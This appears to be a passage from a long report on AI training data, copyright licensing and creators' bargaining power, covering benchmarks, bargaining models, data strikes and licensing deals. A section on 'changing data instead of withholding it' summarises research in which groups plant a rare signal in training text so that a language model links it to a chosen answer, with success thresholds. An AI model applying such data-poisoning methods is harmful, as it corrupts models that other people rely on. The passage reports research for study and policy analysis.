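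Synthetic text may bring back the legal problem a developer was trying to avoid. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it from the Common Pile because it is unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed works can carry an open licence. Some AI companies also restrict how others use their models' output. *Agaram 2.5B* cites a model for reading scanned Indian-language text whose licence treats other models trained substantially on its output as derivatives. Even Apertus 1.5 relied on outside models after pretraining. Its developers used answers from a pool of 24 models, and scores from the Chinese model Qwen3, to teach the larger version which responses people prefer.

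### Comparison with current models

Xu and colleagues compared the 2026 Apertus models with recent competitors. They tested the base versions, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The table gives average scores in per cent for the larger Apertus models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5. OLMo 3's training data is public, while the developer of Qwen3.5 has released the model but not its data.

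| Type of test | Apertus 1.0, 70 billion parameters | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | OLMo 3, 32 billion | Qwen3.5, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 68.1 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 44.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus 1.5 nearly matches Qwen3.5 on multilingual tasks but is about 20 points behind on factual knowledge and 25 on reasoning, mathematics and code. The models also differ in design, amount of training and choice of data, so opt-outs can't be assumed to account for the whole gap. Apertus gained almost 16 points on reasoning, mathematics and code between versions under the same opt-out rule, after its developers added more mathematics and code and trained it on two trillion more tokens.

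Extra training after pretraining also affects model quality. The smaller Apertus 1.5 chatbot scored 87.1% on a standard test of following instructions, while the similar-sized Qwen3.5 scored 84.3%. On a broad knowledge test, Apertus scored 70.5% and Qwen3.5 scored 83.7%. Opt-outs may explain part of the knowledge gap, but measuring how much would require training a second Apertus model on data that includes the excluded sites.

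### Why frontier scale remains untested

Existing results do not show whether withholding works would affect much larger models more or less, but two findings suggest that the effect grows with scale. Larger models seem to learn more from individual articles. In Fan and colleagues' test on the *New York Times*, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters answered 24.4% of the questions correctly, and one with seven billion answered 36.4%. Including blocked medical sites in the training data improved answers to questions about biomedical research only in the model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, not in the one trained on 100 billion.

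The Norwegian experiments with Mistral suggest the opposite, since a model already trained on a great deal of text gained little from publishers' works. Frontier models are trained on far more text than Mistral was, so another thousand novels might make even less difference to them. This argument applies when one group withdraws its works, because the rest of the dataset can partly replace them. If every owner of unlicensed work withdrew at once, much less material would remain to replace what was lost.

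A developer would then run short of text. Comma's two-trillion-token version already repeated some sources up to 16 times, which may have reduced what the model learned from them. Qwen3, a 2025 model that beat Comma on most tests, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with Comma's original mixture would require repeating its smallest sources more than 200 times.

A direct test of how the disputed works affect model quality would require training a frontier model twice, on datasets that differed only in whether they included those works. Few organisations other than the leading developers could afford this.

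## Bargaining power and how developers respond

No experiment has measured how much worse a frontier model would perform without one guild's works, so guilds and developers have to rely on estimates when they negotiate. The price of a licence depends on how much the developer expects to gain from the works, how much legal risk the licence removes, and what each side would have if the talks failed.

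### What sets the price of a licence

Having alternatives can lower the price a developer will pay for works, even if the works remain just as useful to it. Meta, for example, stopped seeking licences for books once it knew it could get them from a pirate library.

Economists often describe such negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each side keeps what it would have had without a deal, and the two sides divide whatever the deal adds. For a licence, this gives:

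price = W + α × (V − D − W)

*V* is the developer's profit from the works under a licence, before it pays the fee. *D* is its profit if the talks fail, and *W* is what the writers could then earn from the works elsewhere. The share α, between 0 and 1, measures the writers' bargaining power and is ½ when the two sides have equal power. This price maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with the writers' gain raised to the power α and the developer's to the power 1 − α.

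Suppose a set of scripts would add $20 million to a developer's profit, and the owner has no other buyer. If the developer cannot get the scripts any other way, two sides with equal bargaining power will split the gain and agree on a price of $10 million. But if the scripts are on fan sites, the developer could copy them and accept a 10% risk of a $30 million judgment. That risk has an expected cost of $3 million, so the developer would expect to make $17 million without a deal. A licence would add only $3 million, and splitting that equally lowers the price to $1.5 million, although the scripts improve the model just as much.

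Bargaining power depends partly on how long each side can wait. A developer with a launch date may be in a hurry, and so may writers who need the money. A union also has to divide its power among its demands, as the Writers Guild did in 2026 when it won far more on health funding than on AI training.

### Ten thousand writers, separately and together

Suppose the works of *n* writers, who all own their copyrights, are worth this much to a developer:

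V(n) = 100 × (1 − e^(−n/2000))

The first 2,000 writers add 63.2 and the next 2,000 add 23.3, because later works mostly repeat what the model has already learned. All 10,000 together are worth about 99.3.

If the developer negotiates with each writer separately, it can treat each one as the last to join. The ten-thousandth writer adds only 0.00034. Even if every writer received that full amount, all 10,000 together would get about 3.4. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) reached the same conclusion without a calculation, stating that a person who threatens to withhold their data has "effectively no bargaining power".

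If all 10,000 writers refuse together, the developer would lose 99.3. With equal bargaining power and no alternatives on either side, the writers' guild would get 49.7, almost fifteen times what they could get separately.

The Shapley value would give these interchangeable writers equal shares of the whole 99.3, or 0.0099 each. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) recommends it for dividing value fairly among contributors, and estimates it from 64 random orders of arrival. But the Shapley value is only a rule for dividing money, and a developer has no reason to pay a total based on it unless the writers can refuse together.

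The guild's power shrinks quickly if the developer has a substitute. Suppose it can freely use other text that is as useful as the works of *m* writers. The guild then adds only:

100 × e^(−m/2000) × (1 − e^(−n/2000))

| Free substitute, measured in writers' works | Developer's value without the guild | What the guild adds | Price with equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 49.7 |
| 2,000 | 63.2 | 36.5 | 18.3 |
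| 4,000 | 86.5 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A substitute lowers the guild's price less if the developer has to pay for it. If the developer had to spend 20 on text as valuable as the works of 4,000 writers, it would make 66.5 without the guild, and the guild's price would rise from 6.7 to 16.4.

Writers who stay out of the guild are substitutes too. If 1,000 of the 10,000 let the developer use their work for almost nothing, the other 9,000 add only 60.0. If half do, the other half add 7.5. This is a serious problem for collecting societies because competition law usually requires them to let members sell separately.

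The example treats all writers as interchangeable, which makes substitution look easier than it sometimes is. Developers can get English prose from many sources besides any one guild, but they have few alternatives to Norwegian publishers for good Norwegian text.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which an AI company sets prices and creators then decide how much effort to put into their work. Even with strong copyright and costless negotiation, the company pays too little to bring about the socially best level of effort, because a dominant buyer gains more from low prices than it loses in quality. The shortfall is largest for the most original creators, because the company prefers representative data. Dai and colleagues call this an "originality penalty".

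The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once. It charges the AI company a price per unit of creative effort plus a lump sum, and pays creators according to what they contribute. The lump sum is needed because, in the simplest version of the model, a unit price alone would pass everything the company gained to the creators and leave nothing to cover the intermediary's costs.

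This is a useful argument for collecting societies, but it depends on the intermediary knowing how hard each creator works and how original the result is. The model shows what a strong society could achieve, but it takes the creators' bargaining power as given and so doesn't explain how a society becomes strong.

### Withholding data

In a "data strike", people jointly deprive a company of training data. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a film recommender. Their main dataset held a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. They removed the data of randomly chosen groups, from 0.01% to 99% of users, trained the recommender on the rest, and repeated this 250 times for each group size.

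Boycotters deleted their ratings and left, while strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the service, which could then offer them only the films with the best average ratings. For each user, the researchers took as many of the recommender's top picks as there were films the user had liked, and counted how many of those films were among the picks. A recommender with all the data found 77.4% of the liked films. This fell to 53.9% when 30% of users boycotted the service, but only to 76.7% when 30% went on strike.

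The small drop understates the strike's effect, because recommending the same popular films to everybody scored within 1.4 percentage points of the full system. Measured against that baseline, the strike eliminated 50.2% of the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method from 1999.

Strikes were less effective against a dataset twenty times as large. A 30% strike destroyed 37.0% of the benefit, but most of that loss fell on the strikers. People who did not strike lost only 4.2% of their benefit, compared with 25.4% on the smaller dataset. The loss to non-strikers is the more relevant figure for writers, because a chatbot doesn't get worse for everyone just because a novelist's own recommendations do. The small loss suggests that a large share of the data can be withdrawn from a large training set without much harm to other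 users.

Strikes by groups with shared tastes had more effect than the groups' size implied. When half of the women went on strike, the system's score fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. A strike by a guild of crime writers might similarly harm a model's crime fiction more than its general ability.

Writers who strike also cannot withdraw works already used to train a model. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that a strike's effect depends on whether regulation can force companies to retrain or delete their models. Anthropic's settlement with authors, for example, let it keep its models. In the United States, a joint refusal by freelance writers would risk an antitrust claim.

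### Changing data instead of withholding it

A group can also coordinate what it contributes. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups that plant a rare signal in their data so that a model learns to link it to an answer the group has chosen. For a perfectly trained classifier, the planted link works with a probability of at least:

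1 − [(1 − s) / s] × Δ × ξ

Here *s* is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary texts that already contain the signal. Δ measures how strongly those texts point to a different answer, with a maximum of 1. If one ordinary text in a thousand contains the signal, a group that controls 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. A smaller group can succeed if the signal is rarer. In 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected the account of how the result changes when training is imperfect.

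They tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times to identify ten computing skills in freelancers' CVs. They used 25,000 of their 29,783 CVs for training. The group inserted an unusual dash after every twentieth word of its own CVs and changed their skill label to one it had chosen. Altering fewer than 125 CVs, or 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make the model assign the chosen skill to almost any CV with the dashes.

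Real freelancers may not control the labels. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the CVs that already listed the skill, which was 1% to 5% of the dataset. The model then included the skill in its answer, but did not reliably rank it first.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an industry-scale model that extends music playlists. Adding one song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data made the model recommend that song more often, though changing a single playlist had little effect. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups acting at once, whose success depends on their sizes and on how well their aims align. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one person's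 data. A company that uses it to protect its users' privacy could also weaken a group's influence.

These results are encouraging for gig workers on a platform that trains on their data, but much less useful to screenwriters, whose scripts are a tiny part of a large model's pretraining data. A developer that noticed strange dashes in the scripts could also delete them. And changing how a model responds to a planted signal does not in itself make the developer pay for the scripts or stop training on them.

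Hardt and colleagues also worked out when people would join such a group. If outsiders get 80% of the benefit members get and membership costs €10, joining is worthwhile only if the group can win each member more than €50. A collecting society has an advantage here because it can reserve its royalties for members. A joint refusal is at a disadvantage because a writer who leaves it can sell to the developer while the others still refuse.

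### The case for bargaining over information

In their 2025 proposal for an antitrust safe harbour, Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue that collective bargaining affects whether people keep producing information. In a competitive market, the price of a good falls towards the cost of making one more unit. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so its producer can earn a return only if something limits copying or use. Such limits include copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting useful conclusions from difficult material.

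AI removes much of that effort. A chatbot can combine the findings of a hundred articles in seconds, and copyright does not protect the facts in them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect producers to respond by investing less, keeping more of their work secret or relying on government money. They also expect volunteers to stop contributing to public projects if the benefits seem to go mainly to large companies.

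The paper argues that power could become concentrated if everyone can analyse public information equally well, because people with enough capital to act on it gain most. Large companies can also pay for research that only they will see. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", a few actors or even one would control most capital and information. Producers' organisations could counter this by holding information on their members' behalf and releasing it under conditions, such as limits on its use or a duty to report.

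Vincent, Prewitt and Li consider regulation and open models as alternatives to collective bargaining. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given AI companies' political influence and the difficulty of coordinating many governments. Open models would help less if the best models stayed closed, or if only wealthy companies could profit from the open ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI reduces the reward for publishing. Dai and colleagues cite research showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. They also cite a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from publishers. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, describe the same problem as the "paradox of reuse", in which a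 search service depends on websites but stops sending them visitors. These losses arise when an answer replaces a visit, so they support the case for bargaining over retrieval more directly than the case for bargaining over training.

The effect on future AI systems is more theoretical. In a second model by Dai and colleagues, better AI leads ordinary creators to rely on it more, which makes their work more alike and less valuable as training data. The price of data then falls too low to attract original creators. Once they leave, no amount of other work can raise the AI's accuracy above a fixed limit.

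The argument about extreme concentration is weaker, because it is a forecast with no estimate of its likelihood. Organisations of producers could also become powerful. For example, a society that controlled most of a country's journalism could favour one developer over another. Still, a society that keeps more reporters and illustrators in work is worthwhile even if it does not prevent a "capital singularity".

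Even that benefit depends on how the payment works. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) modelled a platform that sells both human and AI-generated work, as some stock photography sites do, with two creators, one better than the other. Without payment for training data, the platform had to keep the price of human work low enough for the weaker creator to make sales, or she would leave and take her data with her. When the platform had to share its AI revenue with both creators, it could raise that price. The weaker creator then sold nothing but stayed to supply training data.

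Both creators earned more in the second case, but consumers were worse off. The quality and price of the AI-generated work were the same in both cases, so the payment rule alone caused the displacement. The result depends on the company selling human work alongside AI output, which most chatbot developers don't do. Still, a fair training royalty may not protect demand for photographers' pictures.

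### Developers' alternatives to a collective licence

Developers that want to pay can go directly to the largest owners. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, documented 78 training-data deals from 2020 to 2025. These deals included one worth more than $250 million over five years between OpenAI and the news publisher News Corp, and one worth $60 million a year between Google and the discussion site Reddit. Of 24 major deals, 17 paid only the company that held the material, not the people who made it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) found that only six of 73 deals shared revenue with contributors.

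According to Kohl's *On Neutral Ground*, AI companies committed to an estimated $2.9 billion in licence fees in 2025, which went to a relatively small number of large publishers. Each deal weakens the bargaining position of the owners left out, because it gives the developer a substitute for their work. Some deals also make the seller more dependent on the buyer. News Corp received part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, and a publisher that builds its products on those services will find it costly to switch.

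Developers can avoid old copyrights by commissioning new work. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, reached annual recurring revenue of $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Video creators also shoot footage to order. Commissioning gives people who can still work more bargaining power than people who only own old works, because developers cannot scrape work that does not exist yet. But developers can replace one hired writer with another and use the commissioned scripts in place of a guild's archive.

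Synthetic data reduces the need for human work of any kind. In 2023, Chan and colleagues described it as a threat to the leverage of people who produce data. They cited one study in which feedback from a model improved a chatbot more than human feedback alone, and another in which artificial pretraining text gave a significant part of the benefit of real text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data cannot fully replace varied real data for unusual cases and new subjects. A novelist's distinctive voice may be one of those cases, while routine product copy probably isn't.

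Companies with many users can train on what those users type. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tendency to revise terms of service so that users must consent to training. A writer who pastes a draft into a chatbot may therefore give away a permission that a guild is trying to sell. Reddit's deal with Google relied on similar terms, and the users who wrote the posts were not paid.

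Developers could respond by training in a permissive country, but this threat is clearer than the evidence that they have carried it out. *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining* reports a warning from Martin Senftleben that training may move elsewhere if Europe doesn't develop cheap, large-scale licensing. Japan and Singapore already have broad copyright exceptions for computational analysis. However, many leading developers were American to begin with, so their training in the United States does not prove that European law drove them there. The EU also tries to make relocation less useful. As *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* explains, the AI Act is meant to apply the European opt-out to models offered in Europe, wherever they were trained.

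Secrecy about datasets lowers the price of a licence by making lawsuits less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a developer faced a 10% risk of a $30 million judgment and would pay $1.5 million to avoid it. If poor records halved that risk, it would pay only $750,000. Developers have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding their methods from rivals, but some have resisted disclosure, as xAI did by suing California.

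A developer can also pay for retrieval but not for training. Woahn (2026), in *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content, Part Two*, argues that publishers will earn lasting income only when an AI system uses their material to solve a customer's problem. He co-founded Cashmere.io, which helps publishers sell such uses, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction. It is still plausible for news, because developers need new reporting every day. Screenwriters would gain little, because few people ask a chatbot to fetch an episode's script.

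### The developers' case and the replies

The strongest practical objection to licensing is the number of owners. HarperCollins licensed books for training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. For a book of 100,000 tokens, that is five cents a token. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would cost $750 billion, not including the cost of finding the owners. President Donald Trump made the same objection in 2025, saying "you just can't do it, because it's not doable," as quoted in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

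Nobody proposes that developers pay book prices for every web page, and a royalty set as a percentage of revenue would not grow with the number of tokens. A developer can also license a large share of professional books and journalism through a limited number of publishers. But the International Center for Law & Economics notes that significant hurdles would remain even if collective licensing reduced the cost of negotiation, and Sag argues that ASCAP's approach does not transfer to language models, for technical and economic reasons. The objection is persuasive for ordinary web text, whose authors mostly belong to no collecting society, but much weaker for songs, novels and newspapers, whose owners already have organisations that can sell a licence.

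Developers also point to the public benefit. Millions of people can use a model at once, and one person's use of a text doesn't leave less for others. They argue that any fee makes access more expensive, including for people who want to build something new. Creators reply that the public also benefits from new books, and that someone has to pay for them to be written.

Public opinion seems to favour the creators. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI. They found that 90% of the public and 64% of the AI workers opposed training on copyrighted material without consent. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, mostly in Europe, so the figures may not represent any country's population. They also did not ask whether people would accept a more expensive or less capable chatbot in return.

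Foreign competition is a harder problem. If one country makes its developers pay for training data and another does not, developers in the second can train on more data at lower cost. A country can reduce this advantage by charging all developers that sell there, domestic or foreign, as India proposes to do with a royalty on global revenue. This would not help domestic developers compete in other countries, and it would be hard to enforce against a foreign group that released a free model and had no local business.

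### Large developers, start-ups and open models

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects the largest AI companies. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that relying on licences for scientific literature could make innovation "the privilege of a few resource-rich institutions". How much licensing favours large companies depends on how the fee is set. If a licence costs a flat €50 million, a company with revenue of €5 billion pays 1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of €5 million owes ten times its revenue. Under a tariff of 5% of revenue, the large company pays €250 million and the start-up €250,000.

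Private deals also favour large developers because they can afford lawyers for each negotiation and can pay extra for exclusive rights that keep material from competitors. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and intermediaries' fees the industry is now adopting will be difficult to change. The economist Christian Peukert argues that private deal-making will concentrate both the AI market and the market for content unless everyone can get a licence on standard, non-discriminatory terms. Newstex's *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes* cites him in support of collective licensing.

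A published tariff would remove much of this disadvantage for start-ups if it had no large minimum fee and the licence covered enough works to be worth buying. But if six societies each charged 5% of revenue, a start-up would owe 30% whether or not it made a profit. It would also need staff to keep the records that each licence requires.

The leading developers also have an advantage that no future tariff can remove, because they built their current models partly on works they had not paid for. A new competitor that licensed everything would bear that cost. A royalty on past use would reduce this advantage. Settlements do so less evenly, because they reach only the companies that have been sued.

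Open models need different treatment, because a group that gives its model away has no revenue to share. A fixed fee like the one the National Library of Norway pays would be too expensive for a volunteer project. A society could instead let such projects train for free and charge the companies that sell services built on their models. The society would then have to find out which companies used which model, but downloads of open models leave few records of that.
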